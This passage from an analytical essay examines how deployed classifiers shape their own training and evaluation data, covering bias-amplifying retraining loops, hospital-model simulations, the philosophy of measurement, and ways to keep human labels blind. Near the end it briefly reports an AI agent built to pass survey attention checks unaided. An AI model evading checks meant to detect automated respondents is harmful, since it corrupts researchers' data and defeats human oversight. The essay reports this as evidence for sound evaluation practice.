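Retraining tests only for stability, because the developer has data from the model in use and none from the alternatives.

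The theory's coin-toss example also applies to a video site. Suppose 70% of fans and 30% of other viewers would click on a video if the site made no predictions. The site promotes the video to people it expects to click, which pushes each group's click rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A prediction of 70% for the fans produces a rate of 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where it matches the fans' click rate. The model is then stable, and new data will always match its predictions, although 5% of the fans click only because of the prediction.

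The optimal model for this site predicts an 83% chance that a fan will click, but only about 77% of fans do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey calls this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here means best for the developer's error score, which may not be best for the viewers.

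Repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition. In the boundary illustration with *b* at 0, the factor is *a*.

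If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on one model. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Something roughly like this happens when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy. Each retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 and are always wrong.

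Even when retraining settles, the result can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In one version of its example, a model with the value θ produces data equal to 0.75θ, and retraining sets the new θ equal to the data. Starting from 1, the model moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually 0. Its loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to 0, the highest value possible. Each retrained model fits the latest data better than its predecessor did but performs worse once people use it.

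They built that example to make the point, and the 2020 theory also shows that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Newer work has made stability easier to reach, though it doesn't imply that the stable model is a good one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms reaches stability however the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reach it with few releases, since releasing a model often costs far more than collecting data.

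The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This holds if moderators copy the model's scores without changing their own judgment, but not if their own boundary has moved from 50 to 60, because bringing back the original model would not bring back the original labels.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

A single map from models to data doesn't show how a model influences the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops by what a decision changes.

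| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts used for prediction | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
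| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Police record crime only where they patrol |

Selective labels belong to the last type. Assisted labels fit best under outcome loops, because the model's output changes what the labeller records. But the scheme does not distinguish copying a label once from a lasting change in the labeller's standard, and only the lasting change affects the final result in the boundary illustration.

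Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the outcome loop, users became more likely to click if they got a recommendation and less likely if they didn't. The model started out unbiased but ended up overestimating one group's interest and underestimating the other's, each by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

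The feature loop removed a bias in the platform's records, which at first understated one group's interest by 0.2. Each recommendation produced a new observation of what users wanted, and the error disappeared. Unlike in the other cases, the returning data carried accurate information from outside the model. A loop is harmful when the model's own output replaces such information.

### When a loop amplifies a bias

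*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies the case closest to assisted labelling. In this case, some people tag their photos by hand, while others accept a model's tags. The developer later collects all the photos and trains the next model on them.

If two-thirds of the women in a training set of hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, a model that always gives the likelier answer will tag a woman as a nurse whenever the photo doesn't show which she is. Its tags will then raise the proportion of women labeled as nurses in the next training set. A model that tags a random two-thirds of the women in these unclear photos as nurses will make more mistakes on individual women but leave the overall proportion unchanged, so the more accurate model does more damage to the data.

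Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a limit on how far the bias can grow. If each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, and each newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, the total exaggeration never exceeds:

[(m + k) / m] × δ

The limit is twice δ when people supply half of the new labels, and five times δ when they supply a fifth. The result assumes that the exaggeration doesn't increase as the data grow and that people keep labelling as they did at the start.

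Their experiments mostly fitted this pattern. In one, half of the images showed dogs, and a classifier that exaggerated very little went through 90 rounds of retraining. The share of images it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the training set grew tenfold, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

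The result was much worse for photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these photos female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. The models' bias towards men also grew in categories with mostly men. But most of the exaggeration came from the first round of training, which raised the share by 20 points before any feedback, while the feedback loop added another five to seven.

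A loop can also make a model appear to improve if its developer tracks only one measure. In an experiment with text, one method generated sentences by always searching for the most likely wording. Over 13 rounds, the share of its output that the classifier Detoxify rated toxic fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the original text was toxic. Meanwhile, the text became more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

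### Hospital models retrained after deployment

A hospital model's prediction can affect whether a patient lives, and so change the data used to train the next model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicted death and doctors believed it, they would switch the patient to comfort care, and the patient would die. The false alarm then entered the records as a correct prediction, and the next model learned from it.

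In the simulation, the model's cut-off was set to flag 20% of survivors and reset to the same rate after each update, but the true rate of false alarms kept rising. Consider 1,000 patients who would survive with treatment, of whom the model flags 200. If all 200 lose treatment and die, the records contain 800 survivors and no false alarms. To get back to a recorded rate of 20%, the hospital lowers the cut-off until the model flags another 160 patients. The model now flags 360 of the original 1,000, or 36%. Clean records from before deployment slowed this process in the simulation but did not stop it.

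The AUC stayed almost flat throughout because it depends only on how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking barely changed while the cut-off moved. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend tracking false alarms as well. Their main scenario assumes that doctors believe every false alarm, which is extreme. The damage was much smaller when the simulated doctors were more sceptical.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) studied how helpful predictions affect later models. If a model warns that a patient may die and doctors save them, the records link a dangerous set of test results to survival. A model retrained on those records may then learn that the results are less dangerous than they are. The researchers simulated this by changing outcomes in data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems and retraining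 the models at regular intervals.

In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. One retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly predicted would survive, fell from 44% to 27%. Performance then roughly levelled off. HealthDay (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

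The deaths that the model helped prevent may not be the main cause of that loss. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, and that those patients would die. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would otherwise die, a model with 90% sensitivity correctly flags 900 of them, and saving 5% of those prevents 45 deaths. With a specificity of 44%, the model correctly clears 3,960 patients, and neglecting 1% of them adds about 40 deaths, nearly as many as were prevented. Because the neglected patients looked healthy, a hospital must set a much lower cut-off to catch 90% of deaths. This probably explains part of the fall in specificity.

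A model can also spoil the training data for a different model. In another scenario, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and a team later built a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the second model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The team building the second model might not know that the first had been in use.

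Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had received care because of a prediction, and tried leaving those patients out of the retraining data. Neither approach fully restored the models' performance. Leaving patients out creates its own selective-label problem, because the missing patients are the ones the model rated most at risk.

### Keeping the original labels

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when developers repeatedly train generative models on earlier models' output. The models tend to lose rare cases first and later produce increasingly uniform results. Similarly, a small bias in labels can build up as each model learns from the previous one's answers. How serious the problem becomes depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data when they add new data.

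The reasoning behind Taori and Hashimoto's limit shows how much keeping the original human labels slows the growth of bias. In a worst case, each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by δ, and people supply no labels after the start. If every model learns only from its predecessor's labels, the exaggeration reaches 17δ after 16 rounds of retraining and keeps growing at the same rate. If the developer keeps 20,000 original human labels and adds 5,000 model labels each round, it reaches only about 2.5δ after 16 rounds and grows ever more slowly, though still without limit. Capping it requires a steady supply of new human labels.

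The intensive-care simulation gave a similar result. False alarms rose least when Adam and colleagues retrained the model on all the data, including records from before deployment. Retraining on only the past year was among the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended that approach because a model trained on recent records adapted fastest when the hospital changed its computer system. A team therefore needs to know why its data have changed before deciding how much old data to keep.

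Keeping old labels also preserves old mistakes and old policies. If a platform has deliberately narrowed its rule on insults, a model trained on ten years of decisions will keep enforcing the wider rule unless somebody relabels the old comments.

Developers also need to know which labels came from a model. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried that their translation model would train on its own output from the web. When a person makes a decision with a model's score on screen, the resulting label has no such mark unless the software records that the person saw the score.

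### Harm that raises accuracy, and help that lowers it

A model's effects can distort its evaluation even without retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and then score better than before. In its main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare people the side effects, it starts treating only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it helps.

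Invented numbers show the effect on accuracy. The hospital has 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, and the model looks better because the two groups now differ more. The records are accurate, so a blind reviewer who checked every death would find no errors in the labels. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

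A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But if the hospital treats this gap as a technical fault and retrains the model, the new model will predict 30%, which will be correct for as long as the hospital withholds the treatment. The model will then be stable and well calibrated, and the hospital's new data will contain no sign that 20 of those patients could have lived.

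Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start to base treatment on it, it has not affected patients' outcomes. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or those whose treatment changed do no better or worse as a result. A useful model should therefore make some of its original predictions wrong.

A sepsis warning system can look like a failure because it helps doctors prevent the cases it predicts. In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would develop sepsis. Doctors act on the warnings, and only 10 of the flagged patients fall ill. The hospital has prevented 40 cases, but the share of warnings followed by sepsis has dropped from 50% to 10%, and the AUC from 0.74 to 0.54. A manager who looked only at those figures might switch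 the system off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility should affect how people interpret the Epic Sepsis Model's poor results at the University of Michigan. Those results don't confirm it, because a model that simply works badly in a new hospital would also score low.

A rise or fall in AUC is not enough to show whether a model has helped or harmed patients. When doctors start to treat only high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a good sign if nobody was treated before, because the high-risk patients now do better. It is a bad sign if everyone was treated before, because the low-risk patients have lost a treatment that helped them. These rules come from a deliberately simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. For real hospitals, the researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some groups of doctors access to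 the model and compares patient outcomes between groups.

### Evidence from systems in use

The retraining results from Taori and Hashimoto, Adam and colleagues, and Vaid and colleagues all come from simulations. The data were mostly real, but the researchers decided how many labels came from the model, how often doctors followed its output and what happened to the patients. Such studies can show that a loop can cause harm under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

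Records from working systems are harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted returns showed no clear trend for two and a half years, but may have begun to fall in the last year. The ratio alone could not show whether the hospital had become better at preventing returns or the model had become less accurate.

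The other model predicted suicidal thoughts and attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who was truly at risk. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, not because of a feedback loop or a decline in the model. Among the original group, the number was still about 22. Davis and colleagues reported that the hospital planned to retrain this model, so their figures do not show what retraining would do.

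The Google tool for reviewing videos is a working example of the whole loop. Its moderators accepted only a minority of the hints, whereas the main intensive-care simulation assumed complete trust. By testing the model on labels made without hints, the team could detect whether it had drifted away from the moderators. To detect a change in the moderators' own idea of graphic violence, the team would have needed them to relabel some old videos.

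## When may an instrument define a concept?

Having moderators relabel old videos can show that their idea of graphic violence has changed, but not whether the new idea is worse. Scientists have often let an instrument change a concept and ended up with a better one. People once judged heat by touch, for example, and they now accept that a thermometer reading can show their judgment to be wrong. It isn't obvious why a classifier's output may not likewise take precedence over a moderator's judgment.

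### Measuring temperature without knowing it

The philosopher Hasok Chang told the history of the thermometer in a 2004 book, *Inventing Temperature*. Early instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both ends and disagreed in the middle. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces these readings in degrees Celsius:

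| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To choose between the liquids, an experimenter had to know how each one expands as it gets hotter, and measuring that required a thermometer the experimenter already trusted.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But the calculation relied on the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

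In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354. Air thermometers passed, staying within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, even when Regnault filled them with air at quite different densities.

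This test assumed almost nothing about heat except that a body has only one temperature at a time. It did not prove that air gave the true temperature. If two types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, Regnault could not have used comparability to choose between them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that somebody had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

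Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge starts from the one before and may then correct it. People accepted the first heat-measuring devices because the readings mostly matched what they felt, and later used those devices to correct their sense of hot and cold. Chang compares this to looking in a mirror at the scratched glasses he is wearing, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

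One of Chang's examples shows why repeated correction can work from a poor start. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel's temperature affected the result. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 40 degrees and the vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature. An experimenter who starts with the vessel at 50 degrees gets a mixture at 41. Starting again with the vessel at 41 gives 40.1, and the next round gives 40.01. The readings approach 40 because the experimenter adds fresh liquid in every round. In the earlier retraining example, the moderators and the model also converged, on a boundary of 60, but they were adjusting only to each other.

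The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of kilns so hot that mercury boiled away. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a temperature scale on the shrinkage. Converted to Fahrenheit, his reading for his air furnace was an unlikely 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that anyone who used silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Other chemists used different methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU's notes, Chang concludes that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

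The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that Chang and Bas van Fraassen accept that such histories are circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because each round makes theories and instruments fit together better. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, apply this idea outside physics, to tests of smell. Papale (2024), in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*, extends it to sorting things into classes, as classifiers do.

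### "What the tests test"

The physicist Percy Bridgman went further and identified the concept with the measurement. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, and every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, measuring length with a ruler and measuring it by timing light define two different concepts. Where the results agree, scientists may call both "length", but only for convenience.

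If Bridgman was right, a classifier could not be wrong about toxicity, because toxicity would be whatever it scored as toxic. This is the standard objection to operationalism. Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) that a method that defines its own concept is automatically valid, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good method. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that science would break up into endless separate concepts of length and temperature. Operationalism also makes it hard to explain why scientists replace one instrument with a more accurate one. Bridgman later conceded that his statement went too far when people took it out of context, and complained that he had "created a Frankenstein".

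He wanted people to notice when they had changed the operation but kept the word, and that caution is still useful. By his standard, two versions of Perspective API that gave the same sentences different scores were measuring different things under the same name.

Psychologists embraced operationalism, but its best-known slogan predates Bridgman's book. Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He had some evidence that the tests measured something. People's scores changed little when they repeated a test, and different tests ranked them in roughly the same order. He also called his definition narrow and meant it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

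Boring regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", because readers kept taking the narrow measure for intelligence in the broad everyday sense. When US Army psychologists reported that the average adult had a "mental age" of about 14, people exclaimed that America was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Yet some competent army surgeons had low scores. A year before Boring, Lippmann (1922) had warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. A classifier's owner invites the same mistake by calling its output "toxicity".

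### A gauge that agrees with itself

The case against letting instruments define concepts starts with what counts as evidence. The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it defends a source's reliability with premises from that source. Thomas Reid made the same point in the eighteenth century with the example of trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

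The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such notes, she infers that the gauge is reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable, so every note is true, but she still seems to have learned nothing about its reliability. If it had been stuck on "full", she would still have noted that it was right every time.

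Vogel calls this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argues that the problem affects every theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because such theories make it too easy to know that the source is reliable. An evaluation has the same fault if moderators copy a classifier's outputs and engineers then count the matches.

Most classifiers can be checked independently, at least while some people can still label without them, so it is a weak reply to say that all knowledge is circular in the end. Alston thought that nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception, and that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But he saw that a believer in crystal balls could argue the same way, so the argument can't help anyone tell a good source from a bad one. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about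 Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that Alston was right to be uneasy. People have no substitute for perception as a whole, but they can check most classifiers against labels made without them, as Roxanne could check the fuel gauge with a dipstick.

Regnault, too, compared air thermometers with other air thermometers, but his comparison could have failed, as it did with mercury thermometers. He varied the glass and the density of the air, and either change could have exposed a fault. Running two copies of a locked classifier on the same image is a much weaker check, because the copies will agree however bad the classifier is. Žliobaitė's proposal to train several models by the same protocol and compare their readings is closer to Regnault's method.

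### Construct validity as an argument

Psychologists had to go beyond Boring's starting point because they wanted to know what their tests measured. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to argue for an answer when no single standard is good enough to settle the question.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted that people can come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. Psychologists adopted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had misled the teachers or held back the child's schoolwork. Cronbach and Meehl described this, like the thermometer, as a case of people lifting themselves by their bootstraps "in a legitimate and fruitful way". Vogel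 uses the same image for a fallacy, so calling the use of a classifier "bootstrapping" does not settle whether it is legitimate.

For Cronbach and Meehl, the difference lies in a "nomological network", a set of stated laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. They also correlate at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt students' thinking. The scores have almost no correlation with students' social class or career aims, so they are unlikely to reflect academic ambition, which could also make students dread failing.

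Each of these results could have gone the other way. Cronbach and Meehl insist that nobody can claim to have validated a test without contact with observations and public steps of reasoning. They also treat a very high correlation as suspicious where theory predicts only a weak one. Intelligence grows with age in childhood, but a test item that correlated at 0.95 with age in an elementary school would probably be measuring age rather than intelligence. Similarly, near-perfect agreement between a classifier and its labellers should worry an evaluator if people labelling without it often disagree with each other.

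Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with other measures means little unless someone has validated those measures too. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other arrest-based programs, and that agreement would hide that police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

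These demands are hard to meet for psychological measures as well as for classifiers. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The human standard that a classifier displaces may have had no better support than the classifier.

### When the people being measured respond

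People may behave differently once they know how others classify them, whereas mercury expands in the same way whatever anyone calls it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect of human kinds. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, patients learned how people with the condition were supposed to behave. Their symptoms changed, and clinicians then had to revise their description of the condition. When an instrument's classifications affect people in this way, its later measurements partly reflect those effects.

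Looping does not always spoil a measure. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen about pupils coached for a test. If the coaching also improves their thinking at school, their higher scores are accurate. If it improves only their test-taking, the rise shows that the test is a poor measure of thinking. Similarly, a borrower who starts paying every bill on time to raise a credit score becomes a better risk, as the score indicates, but a commenter who respells an insult to get past a filter is as abusive as before.

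The people who use a measure can change as well. Surrogation is the tendency of managers to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. A manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Wells Fargo's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and managers tracked how many products each customer bought. The bank came to pursue that number instead of the relationships, and staff opened fraudulent accounts to raise it.

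Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler found in experiments that managers tended to make the choice that maximised a measure, even when that choice worked against the strategy. Paying them by the measure made this worse, but the tendency remained without the payments. Paul Black and colleagues later found that showing people a measure could be enough to cause this tendency, even when the researchers told them it mattered no more than others.

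Paying managers by several measures reduced the extra harm from incentives. Surrogation also fell when managers helped to choose the strategy, but apparently not when they only discussed it. Jeremiah Bentley found less surrogation when people could explain their decisions in writing. These studies looked at business decisions, so applying the results to moderators or pathologists is a guess.

Surrogation can be deliberate. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives designed dashboards so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy, and the results suggest this may help at lower levels of a company. A junior moderator who applies a score consistently may likewise do a better job than one who improvises. The danger is greater if the people who could change the score also forget what it was for.

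### Four conditions, and an objection to each

These arguments suggest that an instrument may reasonably redefine a concept if people have several other methods that can produce different results, evidence from outcomes or theory independent of the instrument, and a working way to correct the instrument. If the concept is a contested moral or legal one, whoever changes its meaning also needs the authority to do so.

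Several methods can agree because they share an error, as programs trained on arrests might. Agreement between the pyrometers was evidence, even though neither method was well founded, because they could go wrong in different ways. One timed how fast an object cooled, and the other measured how much air expanded. Likewise, a second language model helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first one's.

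Outside evidence usually depends on instruments and theories too, but it only has to be independent of the particular claim in doubt. For example, a scientist who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated has already assumed that mercury does. The scientist can first check the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on that assumption. The CDC's sepsis definition is not independent in this way when used to evaluate alerts that prompt doctors to order blood cultures.

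Every change to an instrument, including a correction, makes old and new results harder to compare. Locking a tool, as with AIM-NASH, avoids this. A compromise is to follow Bridgman, who required a new measuring operation to give the same results as the old one, within experimental error, wherever scientists could use both. The owner of a classifier can run the old and new versions on the same items and publish the differences. If the differences are large and deliberate, a new name would be more honest. A locked tool can meet the condition as long as someone outside it can show that it is wrong and has the power to replace it.

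The objection to requiring authority is that values can get in the way of good measurement. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* points out that seismologists succeeded in measuring earthquake size because they kept stakeholders' values out of the design and testing. This is a good reason to keep those values out of earthquake measurement, but it is a weaker guide to "toxic" or "fair", because people disagree about what those words should cover and not just about how to measure it. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly argues that scientists can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life.

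Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault, while the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't, so more data cannot settle their disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly as questions of value, because a choice hidden in mathematics is hard to see for those it affects most. When someone with authority sets a definition, people can hold that person responsible for it, even if the definition is unwise.

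### Biopsies, credit and toxicity

AIM-NASH biopsy scores meet the conditions fairly well, but only for use in drug trials. Pathologists working without the tool can and did disagree with it. Regulators can refuse to qualify a new version, and they have the authority to decide what evidence they accept about a drug. However, reviewers cannot correct one-point differences, and the outside evidence covers only scarring. It is therefore reasonable to let the tool make fine distinctions in scarring for now, subject to revision in light of later patient outcomes. Its distinctions in ballooning are closer to a convention that makes trials consistent.

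Whether a credit score may define a concept depends on the concept. A score is a good working definition of default risk among people who get loans, because repayment provides an outside check, competing scores can give different results, and lenders can refit a model that predicts badly. The definition is limited to borrowers because lenders' data leave out rejected applicants. None of this supports treating a score below 620 as a sign of unwillingness to repay. Fannie Mae's authority to decide which loans it buys does not extend to deciding who is trustworthy.

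Toxicity scores meet the conditions least well. Human raters could disagree with Perspective, which partly satisfied the first condition. But Jigsaw did not tie the labels to an outcome outside the score, such as whether people left the discussion, and it often corrected the model without telling users. It neither had nor claimed special authority to decide what counted as toxic for hundreds of research projects. A website that answered to its readers for the results was entitled to use the score as a rough filter for its own comment section. Researchers who treated a score above 0.7 as the definition of toxicity had much less justification.

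## What keeps evaluation against human labels meaningful?

Letting an instrument define a concept is safer when somebody can still show that the instrument is wrong. For most classifiers, this requires labels or outcomes that the classifier has not influenced. Evaluators can get these in several ways, which differ in the kind of influence they detect and the resources they require.

### A blind random sample

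The simplest check is to pick items at random from current work, hide the classifier's output and ask the usual labellers to judge them. Comparing these labels with the ordinary assisted ones gives an estimate of the adoption rate. If adoption works as in the simple formula given earlier, the rate is:

a = (assisted agreement − blind agreement) / (1 − blind agreement)

Suppose moderators agree with a classifier on 87% of comments when they can see its scores and on 74% when they cannot. Then a is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.5, which is consistent with moderators copying half of their labels from the classifier.

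A blind sample of 400 comments estimates an agreement rate near 80% with a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. In the example, the true blind rate could be between about 70% and 78%, which puts the adoption rate between 40% and 57%. This range is narrow enough to distinguish heavy copying from light copying. Halving the margin of error would take 1,600 comments.

Labeling time depends on the task. Crowdworkers studied by Schroeder and colleagues averaged 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions, so one person could label 400 in six hours. Research staff took a median of 428 seconds to read a cancer patient's note by hand. At that rate, 400 notes would take about 48 hours of trained staff time.

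Random samples contain few examples of rare categories. If 10% of comments are toxic, a sample of 400 includes only about 40 toxic ones, and if measured recall is 75%, the true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 88%. The evaluator can instead sample more heavily from comments that the classifier flagged or nearly flagged, then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of all comments. Sampling only flagged comments would require even less labeling, but it wouldn't show what the classifier misses.

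The estimate also cannot show whether the scores made the labels better or worse. Finding out requires a third judgement of the disputed comments by someone who has seen neither the score nor the earlier labels.

### Blind labellers with a chatbot open

A label is not blind if the person giving it asked a language model for the answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a later experiment by a larger group including the same three researchers, about 30% used one when nobody had mentioned language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

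More recent evidence suggests the problem has become harder to control. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants from an online research panel said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys unaided, and it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

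These studies covered writing and surveys, so they don't establish how many annotators use a model to choose labels. Annotators may be less tempted to do so when a label takes one click. But a click leaves no text to check for signs of model use, and applying a long policy to a difficult post may be tiresome enough to tempt annotators to use a chatbot.

When labelers secretly use AI, a classifier's influence looks smaller than it is. In the moderation example, suppose labelers copied 30% of the supposedly blind labels from the classifier. Blind agreement would be 82% instead of 74%, and the estimated adoption rate would be 29% instead of 50%. Copying from an unrelated model would distort the estimate less, though the two models might share mistakes.

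Evaluators can check whether labellers are consulting language models by adding items that popular models get wrong and attentive people get right. A labeller who repeatedly makes the models' mistakes has probably used one. But these items go out of date as models improve, and they won't catch someone using a better model than the evaluator tested. Supervised labelling on a locked-down computer is more reliable, but it costs more and limits who can take part.

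### A few blind labels and many machine labels

Blind labels are expensive and machine labels are cheap, so statisticians have worked out how to combine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed using people to measure the machine's average error and then subtracting that error from the machine's result. To estimate an average, such as the share of comments that are toxic, the formula is:

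Estimate = average machine label on the large set − average of (machine label − human label) on the small set

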